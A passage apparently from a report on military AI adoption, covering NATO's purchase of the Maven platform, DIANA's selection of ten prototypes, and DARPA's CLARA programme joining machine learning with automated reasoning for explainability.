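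DAIS ITA says that several of its results were already moving into civil and military development programmes, but its overview does not identify them. Maven is one possible route into service, since it accepts tools from other companies. NATO's DIANA programme recently chose ten prototypes for Maven from 425 applications. Colonel David, who announced the selection, did not say whether any of the ten would explain a model's outputs.

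DARPA has returned to the combination that the alliance favoured. Its CLARA programme aims to join machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The stated reason is that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military work. NATO's purchase of Maven in six months suggests that this difficulty does not slow every buyer, at least when the product is a planning and data platform that staff can try in exercises first.
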